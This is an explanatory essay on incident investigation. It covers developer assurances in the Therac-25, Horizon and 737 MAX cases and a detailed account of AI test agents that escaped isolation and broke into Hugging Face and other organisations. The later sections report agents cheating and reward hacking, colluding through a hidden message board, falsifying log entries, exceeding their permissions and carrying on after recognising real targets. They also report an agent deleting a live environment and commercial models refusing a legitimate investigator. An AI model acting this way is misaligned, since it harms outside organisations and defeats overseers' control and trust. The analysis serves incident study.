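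Dehghantanha and Homayoun would grade each claim by how much access its source had, so a single report can include the provider's high-confidence finding alongside weaker ones from the deployer and outsiders. When investigators can't get evidence, they ask the provider for it or record the gap. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer this as a first framework, which nobody has yet evaluated on a set of real investigations.

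An investigator's access to the system limits how confident they can be, but good access does not guarantee high confidence. A developer with the weights may have only a rough method for tracing training data and a stake in the finding, while a bank that has changed one instruction and replayed 200 enquiries can be very sure what that instruction does. Each confidence grade therefore needs a stated reason.

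Suppose the first bank has also replayed its enquiries with an earlier copy of the document library, and the rate of harmful advice hardly changed. Its finding might read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Cause | The assistant recommended the bridging loan mainly because its instructions told it to choose the lowest first-year cost. The bank had meant the lowest total cost. This was a specification error. |
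| Contributing factors | The interest-rate change of March 20 may have made the error more harmful. The replays could not settle by how much. |
| Confidence | High for the instruction, because clarifying it cut harmful advice from 18% to 1% in replays. Medium that no doctored document played a part, because the bank holds the library's history but an administrator could have edited it. Low that the model's training data were clean, because only the provider has them. |
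| Not examined | The training data, and the conversations from April 2 to 4, which are missing from the chat log. |
| Prediction | With the corrected instructions, at most 15 of 400 new enquiries will lead to harmful advice. The old instructions will also favour an invented loan with a low first-year cost and a large final fee, and the corrected ones will not. |

If the true rate after the repair were 2%, the bank would expect about 8 harmful answers in 400, and the chance of seeing more than 15 would be below 1%. At the old rate it would expect about 72. Passing this test would not rule out a doctored sheet. The invented loan is a harder test because a doctored sheet for the bridging loan would give the assistant no reason to prefer a different loan that nobody has ever sold, whereas the faulty instruction would. If the assistant does not favour the invented loan under the old instructions,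 the bank should reopen the investigation, even if the complaints have stopped.

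## When the developer says the failure is impossible

After an incident, developers sometimes say that the suspected failure could not have happened. An investigator who accepts this gives that failure a prior probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. The investigator then has to attribute the incident to something else, such as an intruder, a careless user or bad luck.

In the second lender's case, the three observations gave specification error a probability of 73% and tampering 16%. If the lender had first believed an assurance that its assistant's objective could not be wrong, its priors would have been 20% for tampering and 80% for world change. The same observations would then have raised tampering to 59%, and the lender would have looked for an intruder when most of the evidence pointed to its own instructions.

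A low prior does less damage than a prior of zero. If the assurance had reduced the prior for specification error to 5%, the observations would have raised it to 13%. One more result that was 20 times as likely under specification error as under either tampering or world change would then have raised it to 74%.

### Four kinds of assurance

Developers know their systems better than anyone else, so their assurance that a failure is impossible carries some weight. How much weight it carries depends on the kind of claim and the evidence for it.

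| Assurance | Evidence that would support it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "It has never happened" | The number of comparable uses, and a reporting system that would have picked up failures | Users did not report failures, or nobody connected the reports |
| "The design rules it out" | A named safeguard, tests of it, and records showing that it worked on the day | The safeguard depends on the part under suspicion |
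| "Our logs show nothing" | A deliberate test failure that appears in the logs | The fault also affected the log, or the log doesn't cover that kind of event |
| "It was user error" | A record of what the user saw and did, and evidence that a reasonable user would have acted differently | The system invited the mistake or failed to stop it |

Statements about what is possible after an incident need the same support. Replit's agent wrongly said that nobody could roll back its deletion, and Tesla wrongly said that it did not have the Key Largo crash data. The people who build a test environment can also be wrong about whether it is offline, as the next section describes.

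### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did, and that beam had to pass through a metal target and a filter on a rotating turntable. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the full beam could hit the patient. Earlier models had independent hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software.

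*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Only eleven Therac-25 machines had been installed.

| Accident | AECL's response | What the response missed |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | Its engineers told the hospital's physicist that the suspected beam fault was not possible | AECL did not investigate, even after the patient sued |
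| Hamilton, July 1985 | It suspected a faulty switch, and said its repair had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude" | It had not reproduced the switch fault |
| Yakima, December 1985 | It wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases | AECL already knew of the Hamilton injury, and the Marietta patient had sued |
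| Tyler, March 1986 | It said the machine could not overdose a patient, and suggested an electrical problem | Independent engineers found no electrical fault |
| Tyler, April 1986 | It could not reproduce the fault until the hospital explained how | The fault depended on how fast the operator typed |
| Yakima, January 1987 | It checked the hardware for a week, then found a second software fault | Correcting the first software fault would not have removed the second |

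These assurances changed how hospitals interpreted their evidence. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in 1985, the staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They later wrote that the claimed improvement in safety had kept them from suspecting an overdose. Being told that there had been no other cases also made each hospital's case look like a freak event.

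The machine's display was misleading too. At Tyler in March 1986, the operator requested 202 units of radiation, and the display showed that the patient had received 6. He had actually received a massive overdose, which saturated the instruments that measured the dose. A log of those readings would have supported AECL's denial.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine after this accident and could not reproduce the error message, "Malfunction 54". The hospital put the machine back into use on April 7, and four days later it overdosed a second patient. Both Tyler patients died from their overdoses.

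Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. She had typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" for electron and returned to the bottom of the screen. After much effort they got the message to appear again and found that it depended on how fast the correction was typed. The program took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished the correction within that time, one part of the program acted on the new entry while another kept the old settings. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce the fault at will. AECL's engineer, who had reported that he could not reproduce it, succeeded once Hager told him about the speed.

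AECL's March 1983 safety analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and of its selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The analysis explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. If 4 × 10⁻⁹ was meant as a probability per treatment, the computer should have selected the wrong mode about once in 250 million treatments, but one hospital had two very similar failures within three weeks.

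Leveson and Turner suggest that the claim of five orders of magnitude came from multiplying the switch's failure probability by those of other safeguards. Even if that calculation was right, it described only the switch. If the switch accounted for a tenth of the risk of an overdose, a perfect switch would remove only that tenth. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose as well.

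The fault behind the last accident was in a one-byte counter. The program checked the turntable's position only when this counter was above zero, and it added one to the counter on each pass. A byte cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button during one of these passes. AECL's quality manager said that changes designed after the Tyler accidents, but not yet installed at Yakima, would have prevented the overdose.

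The final repair added hardware that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, regardless of what the software was doing. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration then wrote that he could not be certain that all the software faults were gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. His assurance was better than any of AECL's earlier ones because he admitted that faults might remain and relied on safeguards that others could test.

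### What a clean record can show

"It has never happened" and "we could not reproduce it" are both claims about trials without a failure. Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

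For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand clean tests therefore cannot exclude a failure rate of just under 3 in 1,000. Over a million conversations, that rate would produce nearly 3,000 failures. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a thousand tests would still show no failures 37% of the time. For the bank, 200 replays without any harmful advice would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.5%.

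The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. If each had received only one treatment, the bound would be 6 in 1,000. They received more, so the true bound was lower, but still far above 10⁻¹¹, which would take about 300 billion failure-free trials to support.

The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use. AECL said it had tested the software for 2,700 hours of use. If nobody corrected an entry within eight seconds during those hours, there were no relevant trials, and the bound doesn't apply to the Tyler fault. For an assistant like the bank's, the bound doubles to 6/n if reviewers notice only half of the harmful answers.

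Missing reports can make a record look clean. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the Food and Drug Administration knew of less than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. If each incident had a 1% chance of being reported, there would be a 5% chance that none of 298 incidents was reported.

Testing takes too long to confirm a very low failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Its average time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for a failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

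They also examined two ways around this problem. One is to correct faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For six experimental programs, finding the last fault that needed correcting would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a program. In an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

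The same doubt applies when a developer says that a second AI model checks every answer. If each model misses 1 harmful answer in 100, the two together will miss 1 in 10,000 only if their mistakes are unrelated. Two models with similar training may well make similar mistakes.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. A chat assistant is fairly close to this, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three million conversations without a failure would support a claim of about one failure in a million, if they resembled real conversations and somebody judged every answer correctly. That is useful assurance for loan advice. More generally, Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that one can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

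### What a formal proof can rule out

A formal proof shows by logic that a program meets its specification for every input the proof covers, including those nobody would think to test. An attempt to prove that the Therac-25's beam stays off when the turntable is in the wrong position could have exposed the machine's counter fault, because the proof would have failed at the 256th pass.

But Butler and Finelli point out that software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification. Four kinds of failure therefore remain possible after a successful proof.

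- **The specification is wrong.** Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, such as an omitted condition, and that the coding errors in the Therac-25 were unusual.
- **An assumption no longer holds.** A proof that Ariane 4's software could not overflow might have relied on Ariane 4's flight path, and would have told nobody what would happen on Ariane 5.
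- **A different program was running.** Someone may have altered it after the proof, or installed the wrong version.
- **Something outside the program failed.** A proof about code doesn't cover a broken sensor or a faulty chip unless it models them.

Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. Nobody has designed a language model that way, and there is no formal definition of good loan advice to prove it against. A developer can still prove something about the scaffold, such as that no loan application leaves the bank without an employee's approval. That proof holds however badly the model behaves, although the employee may approve a bad loan.

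### Horizon

The UK Post Office's assurances about its Horizon accounting system helped convict innocent people. Fujitsu supplied the system, which branches began using in 1999. Subpostmasters, who run most branches, had to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, more than 700 were convicted between 2000 and 2015.

The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust. In 2015 it also said publicly that neither it nor Fujitsu could alter the transactions in a branch's accounts. Together, these claims ruled out a software fault and interference by anyone outside the branch, which left theft or carelessness by the subpostmaster or staff as the possible explanations for a shortfall.

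A group of 555 subpostmasters challenged this in court. The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) found that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts on numerous occasions, and that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The court found that the original system, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its successor was somewhat better but still had many faults, and the version in use at the time of the trial was far more robust. A witness could therefore have truthfully called Horizon robust in 2019 without saying anything useful about a shortfall in 2005.

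Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which the claimants had to fight to obtain. An investigator who hears that a system has no relevant faults should ask for that kind of record first.

The law made the assurances harder to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone who relied on a computer document in a criminal case in England and Wales to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change.

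A defendant can rebut the presumption that the software worked correctly. The Ministry of Justice says that if the defence shows it may not have, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it did. But subpostmasters needed Horizon's internal records to show that the software may have failed, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held those records.

Thimbleby, who criticises the presumption, accepts in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that it speeds up cases and avoids technical arguments about every computer. The government has argued that changing it could cause long delays, because almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, replied that the more widespread such evidence becomes, the less reason there is to leave it "above the law", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims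 and Courts Bill 2024-26*. A possible compromise would be to keep the presumption for routine records but require prosecutors to disclose a system's known faults and change history whenever a case depends on that system.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore section 69 (text in Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The presumption was still in place when the Lords debated the subject again on March 10. According to Parallel Parliament, one peer who had met the minister had the impression that she would address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead of legislation. Kidron warned that AI systems that invent information made the presumption even less credible.

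The Post Office was meanwhile opposing the first appeal over Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish said in the same debate that the organisation still seemed to be arguing that the computer cannot be wrong. In June, Flinders (2026) reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a clear case that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

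### Blaming the user at Boeing and Amazon

After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing said the model was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". A flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing's safety case relied on pilots recognising the problem and responding within seconds using an existing procedure. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, after another false reading. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the many alarms that a failed sensor would set off at once, so Boeing had not tested whether pilots would respond as expected in those conditions.

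Amazon's dispute over Kiro, its AI coding agent, is less serious and less clear. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

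Amazon blamed the interruption on a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) rather than its AI coding tool, Kiro, which it said was not needed for the fault to occur, since any developer tool or a manual change could have caused the same problem. An AWS spokesperson says in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon also said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and brought no customer enquiries. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

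This argument is reasonable. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its permissions had been narrower, so the broad permissions were probably a but-for cause, and narrowing them protects against careless people and agents. But Kiro's decision could also be a but-for cause. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepts that a person could have made the same error, but points out that Kiro made this one.

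The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Amazon could test this by giving Kiro the same task and permissions 200 times in a copy of the environment and counting the deletions. It could then compare the result with how often engineers with similar access had deleted a live environment to carry out a comparable task. If Kiro deleted the environment much more often than the engineers did, its involvement was not a coincidence.

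Outsiders can't make this comparison because Amazon never published its internal report on the incident, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. On the public evidence, the permissions were an ordinary defect that contributed to the outage, and Amazon has not shown that the cause was "not AI".

### When the developer is right

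Some denials turn out to be correct. In April 2021 a Tesla Model S hit a tree in Spring, Texas, and caught fire, killing both men in it. A local police official said nobody had been in the driver's seat, and many people blamed Autopilot. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that data recovered so far showed Autopilot had not been switched on.

The NTSB's investigation supported him. Security video showed the owner getting into the driver's seat, and the damage to the steering wheel was consistent with someone sitting behind it. The board concluded in 2023 that the driver had lost control because of excessive speed and intoxication, and that Autopilot was not a factor. The same company wrongly said it did not have the data from Key Largo. When a company gives a false assurance, investigators have good reason to check its next one, but not to assume that it is also false.

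The evidence described earlier also supports Anthropic's denial that it deliberately degraded its Claude models in 2025, although users were right that the answers had got worse. An investigator who rejects a user's explanation should still take seriously the problem the user reported.

### Checking an assurance

An investigator can treat any assurance as a hypothesis and test it in three steps.

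1. Restate it as a claim that evidence could refute, naming the version, the dates, the conditions and, if the claim is about frequency, the rate.
2. List everything that has to be true for the claim to hold.
3. Check each item against the incident, using records that the developer could not have changed wherever possible.

Suppose the company that built the bank's scaffold says the assistant could not have recommended an unsuitable loan, because the affordability calculator checks every recommendation. The risk office restates this as "Between March 24 and the day the bank stopped the assistant, the calculator blocked every loan for which the customer had a cheaper option." The office then lists the assumptions behind this statement and checks them.

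| Assumption | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The calculator ran every time | Match its log to the 140 harmful conversations | It ran in all 140 |
| The running code was the approved code | Calculate the hashes on another machine | They match |
| It used current interest rates | Compare its stored rates with the central bank's | They match |
| A loan that fails the check cannot reach the customer | Submit an invented loan that should fail | The scaffold blocks it |
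| The check compares each loan with cheaper ones | Read the code, then submit an affordable loan that costs too much | The calculator approves it, because it tests only whether the customer can afford the repayments |

The check ran and worked as designed, as the company said, but it was never meant to prevent this failure. The office should therefore put a faulty instruction back on its list of possible causes, though the failed assurance doesn't prove that the instruction caused the failure. If all five assumptions had held, the office could have given a faulty instruction a low probability and recorded the figure and its reasons, so that it could revise them if one of the results later proved wrong.

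## A full example: the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is a much harder case than the bank's. Roughly 700 AI agents took part, two companies each held some of the evidence, and for a week neither knew that the other had the rest.

### How the two companies connected their evidence

| Date | Event | How people interpreted it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detects scanning inside OpenAI's research network | Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
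| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that an internal software service has been taken over | OpenAI treats it as a security flaw, repairs it and resumes testing on July 7 |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder and shuts it out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | It blames an autonomous agent running on an unknown model |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
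| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert | Responders connect it to the cybersecurity test but not to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The companies compare evidence | They recognise that they are investigating the same incident |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system of agents that took thousands of actions over a weekend and reached internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It suggested that the agents ran on either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a downloadable model without restrictions.

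Both suggestions assume a hostile operator. Hugging Face did not mention that the attack could be a developer's own test, although it had noticed that the agents seemed to run on software made for security research. The omission is understandable because OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers, and finished in hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the intruder's 17,600 actions failed, and that every destructive command it sent to cloud services was in a mode that only simulates the result. This makes vandalism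 unlikely but does not rule out theft, because a careful thief might also have only simulated destructive commands.

Comparing the two companies' records produced the decisive evidence. OpenAI's responders had found an outside storage account that the agents were using, and had preserved files from it that included Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It reported that it had also found the same storage account, and the network name of an OpenAI system, in its investigation.

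The credentials alone would have left some doubt, because the agents had found some of them exposed on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. The network name and the storage account were much harder to explain as coincidence. Neither company could have settled the question so quickly alone, because OpenAI's name for the internal system meant little to Hugging Face until OpenAI got in touch, and OpenAI could not see Hugging Face's logs.

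### Two earlier warnings

On June 27, the responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, and saw that agents were using a shared internal service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The scanning may not have alarmed them because it is normal behaviour for an agent in a hacking exercise. But the agents in this test were supposed to work in isolation, so any exchange of messages meant that the isolation had already failed.

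On July 5, OpenAI found an unauthorised user with lasting access to the same service, along with other signs of a takeover. The company took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. That was a sound response to an ordinary defect, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Some responders had known about the board since June 27, but the information had not reached the people deciding whether to resume testing.

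Testing resumed on July 7, with the known flaw repaired. By July 8, agents had reached the internet again, and they then exploited a different flaw. The repair had closed one route out but hadn't changed what made agents look for one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched after testing resumed, so this intrusion would not have happened without the decision to resume.

Agents had already begun leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim has the same weakness as Uber's claim about its revised software, because OpenAI built the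 monitoring after learning what to look for.

### The competing explanations

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | What Hugging Face saw: an intruder with stolen credentials taking control of its machines | Any human attacker, since the agents acted without one |
| Specification error | Why agents tried to cheat on the test | Why they were able to get out |
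| World change | Why OpenAI's isolation failed when it did | Why agents tried to leave, and the fact that OpenAI had introduced the more capable models itself |
| Ordinary defect | The particular software flaws that the agents used at both companies | Why the agents were looking for flaws at all |

For Hugging Face this was an attack, and the company was right to treat it as one. Whatever the motive, it had to remove the intruder, replace its own credentials and fix the vulnerability. It traced the causes back to the earliest one it could repair, a flaw in its processing of datasets, and called that the "root vulnerability". OpenAI could trace them further back, to the test and the training of its models.

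OpenAI emphasizes cheating in its account. In ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret piece of text. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and the test's developers had warned that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

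That is strong evidence that the impossible tasks mattered, but difficulty was not the only factor. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, and agents with impossible tasks probably keep working for longer. OpenAI could separate the effects of difficulty and reasoning time by giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same limits on their reasoning.

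The agents had also learned during training to cheat. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a simulated social media site show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

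This fits the first kind of specification error described earlier, a reward that gives harmful behaviour a high score. But a rise during training doesn't prove that the reward caused it, because the models were becoming more capable at the same time. OpenAI has not reported retraining a model without the flawed tasks.

OpenAI has tested the instructions by running ExploitGym with the standing instructions and scaffold from its commercial products. Attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. This result shows that the setting had a large effect, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the scaffold together, so their effects can't be separated, and it describes at least some of these experiments as preliminary. The test's own instructions were to use only the specified weakness, with a warning that any other approach would fail, so the result doesn't mean that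 they were unclear.

The third explanation concerns isolation, which OpenAI had designed around its understanding of the threat at the time. Agents could not contact the internet directly, but they could reach a shared service that had outside connections. This was inadequate for models that could find new flaws in the service, though it might have been enough for less capable ones.

Nobody had updated the isolation requirements to match the models, and that is a more accurate description of what went wrong than "world change". For the people who built the test environment, conditions had moved beyond those they had designed for, but OpenAI controlled the change. The new condition was its own model, much as the new condition for Ariane 4's software was a different rocket. OpenAI also chose to run tens of thousands of agents, some for days. Calling this a world change would obscure who could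 have prevented the harm.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000. They interviewed nine researchers and examined about 1,300 complete records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

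About 1,200 agents used that board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available but ran here without its cybersecurity safeguards. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began soon took part.

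In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. The main reasons they gave for joining anyway were that they expected it to help the whole group cheat and that they were generally inclined to help other agents. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, which may have encouraged this inclination. Some agents risked their own chances of passing by running experiments to get information for the others.

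Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers, but believed that a scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

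OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Hugging Face might then have been spared, but OpenAI's results would have overstated its models' abilities. The disagreement also affects the remedy. Keeping solutions off public sites would help if the agents came for solutions, but would probably make little difference if they came to learn about the scorer.

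### Limits of the inquiry

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records came from July 7 or later. The inquiry therefore excluded the first messages in May and the agents' takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's response and planned repairs were adequate. Those questions bear most directly on responsibility and prevention, and the public mostly has only OpenAI's own account of them.

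Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model either, because OpenAI had encrypted it and closed it even to its own researchers. That was sensible containment, but it ruled out replays. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available but accounted for only a small share of the agents.

The choice of records was another limit. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit it added a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. To check how complete the set was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But they had no comparable sample of the many agents that never used the board, so they could not say why some agents used it and others did not.

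There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out deliberate deception. Analysing the same sample with another company's model would have been a useful check.

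They also found falsified entries in about 7% of the records, but OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Investigators should therefore rely on such logs only where they agree with records the agents could not reach.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important beyond what they noted in the text. They also admit that, while writing, they considered whether other companies would invite investigators in future. Even so, they contradicted OpenAI on the motive, so the inquiry was clearly more than a formality.

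### A finding from the public evidence

In the format used for the bank, a finding might read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Cause | Agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat. They could do so because their isolation was inadequate. Training that had rewarded cheating, together with impossible tasks, probably made them try. The second part is a specification error. |
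| Contributing factors | Software flaws at both companies, credentials left exposed on the internet, and a shared service that let agents exchange messages. |
| Confidence | High that the agents were OpenAI's, because the two companies' records match. High that better isolation would have prevented the intrusion, because the agents needed the internet to reach Hugging Face. Medium for the role of training and the impossible tasks, because nobody has published a test that changes only one of them. |
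| Not independently examined | The training runs, events before July 7 except for a single record, events after July 13, and OpenAI's handling of the early warnings. |
| Prediction | In a sealed copy of the environment, GPT-5.6 Sol agents will try to break out far less often if every task is solvable. If they try almost as often, the impossible tasks were not a main cause. |

### Anthropic's first review

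OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on July 23. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It had identified all three by July 24. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

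All three incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machines. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could search. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
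|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Agents exploited unknown software flaws | A misunderstanding with a contractor left the connection open |
| Agents involved | About 700 in the attack, working together | One in each run, working alone |
| What the instructions left open | Little, since they named the one permitted method | Where the model could search |
| Who discovered the harm | The victim, within days | Anthropic, up to several months later |

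The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real but decided that it was still in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

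Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the scaffold used to run a test). On this view, the models followed their instructions but relied on a false statement about their surroundings. That explains why they attacked real systems without having to escape from anything, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after it had recognised a real company.

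### The revised diagnosis

Anthropic first modified that judgment a month later. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, still described a failure of operational security but added two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence in a way that justified continuing, and they were willing to do harm for a narrow task. Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks were partly responsible.

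To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, and makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible too. It doesn't show how much a smaller number of flawed tasks in either company's real training contributed.

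A full assessment followed on September 9. Anthropic had found a fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, so its finding of no other incidents covered fewer runs than it had seemed to. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

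It also tested the July explanation by replaying parts of the incidents with edited evidence. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it believed they were simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped the attacks. When the evidence was clearer, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single results from the incident, without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

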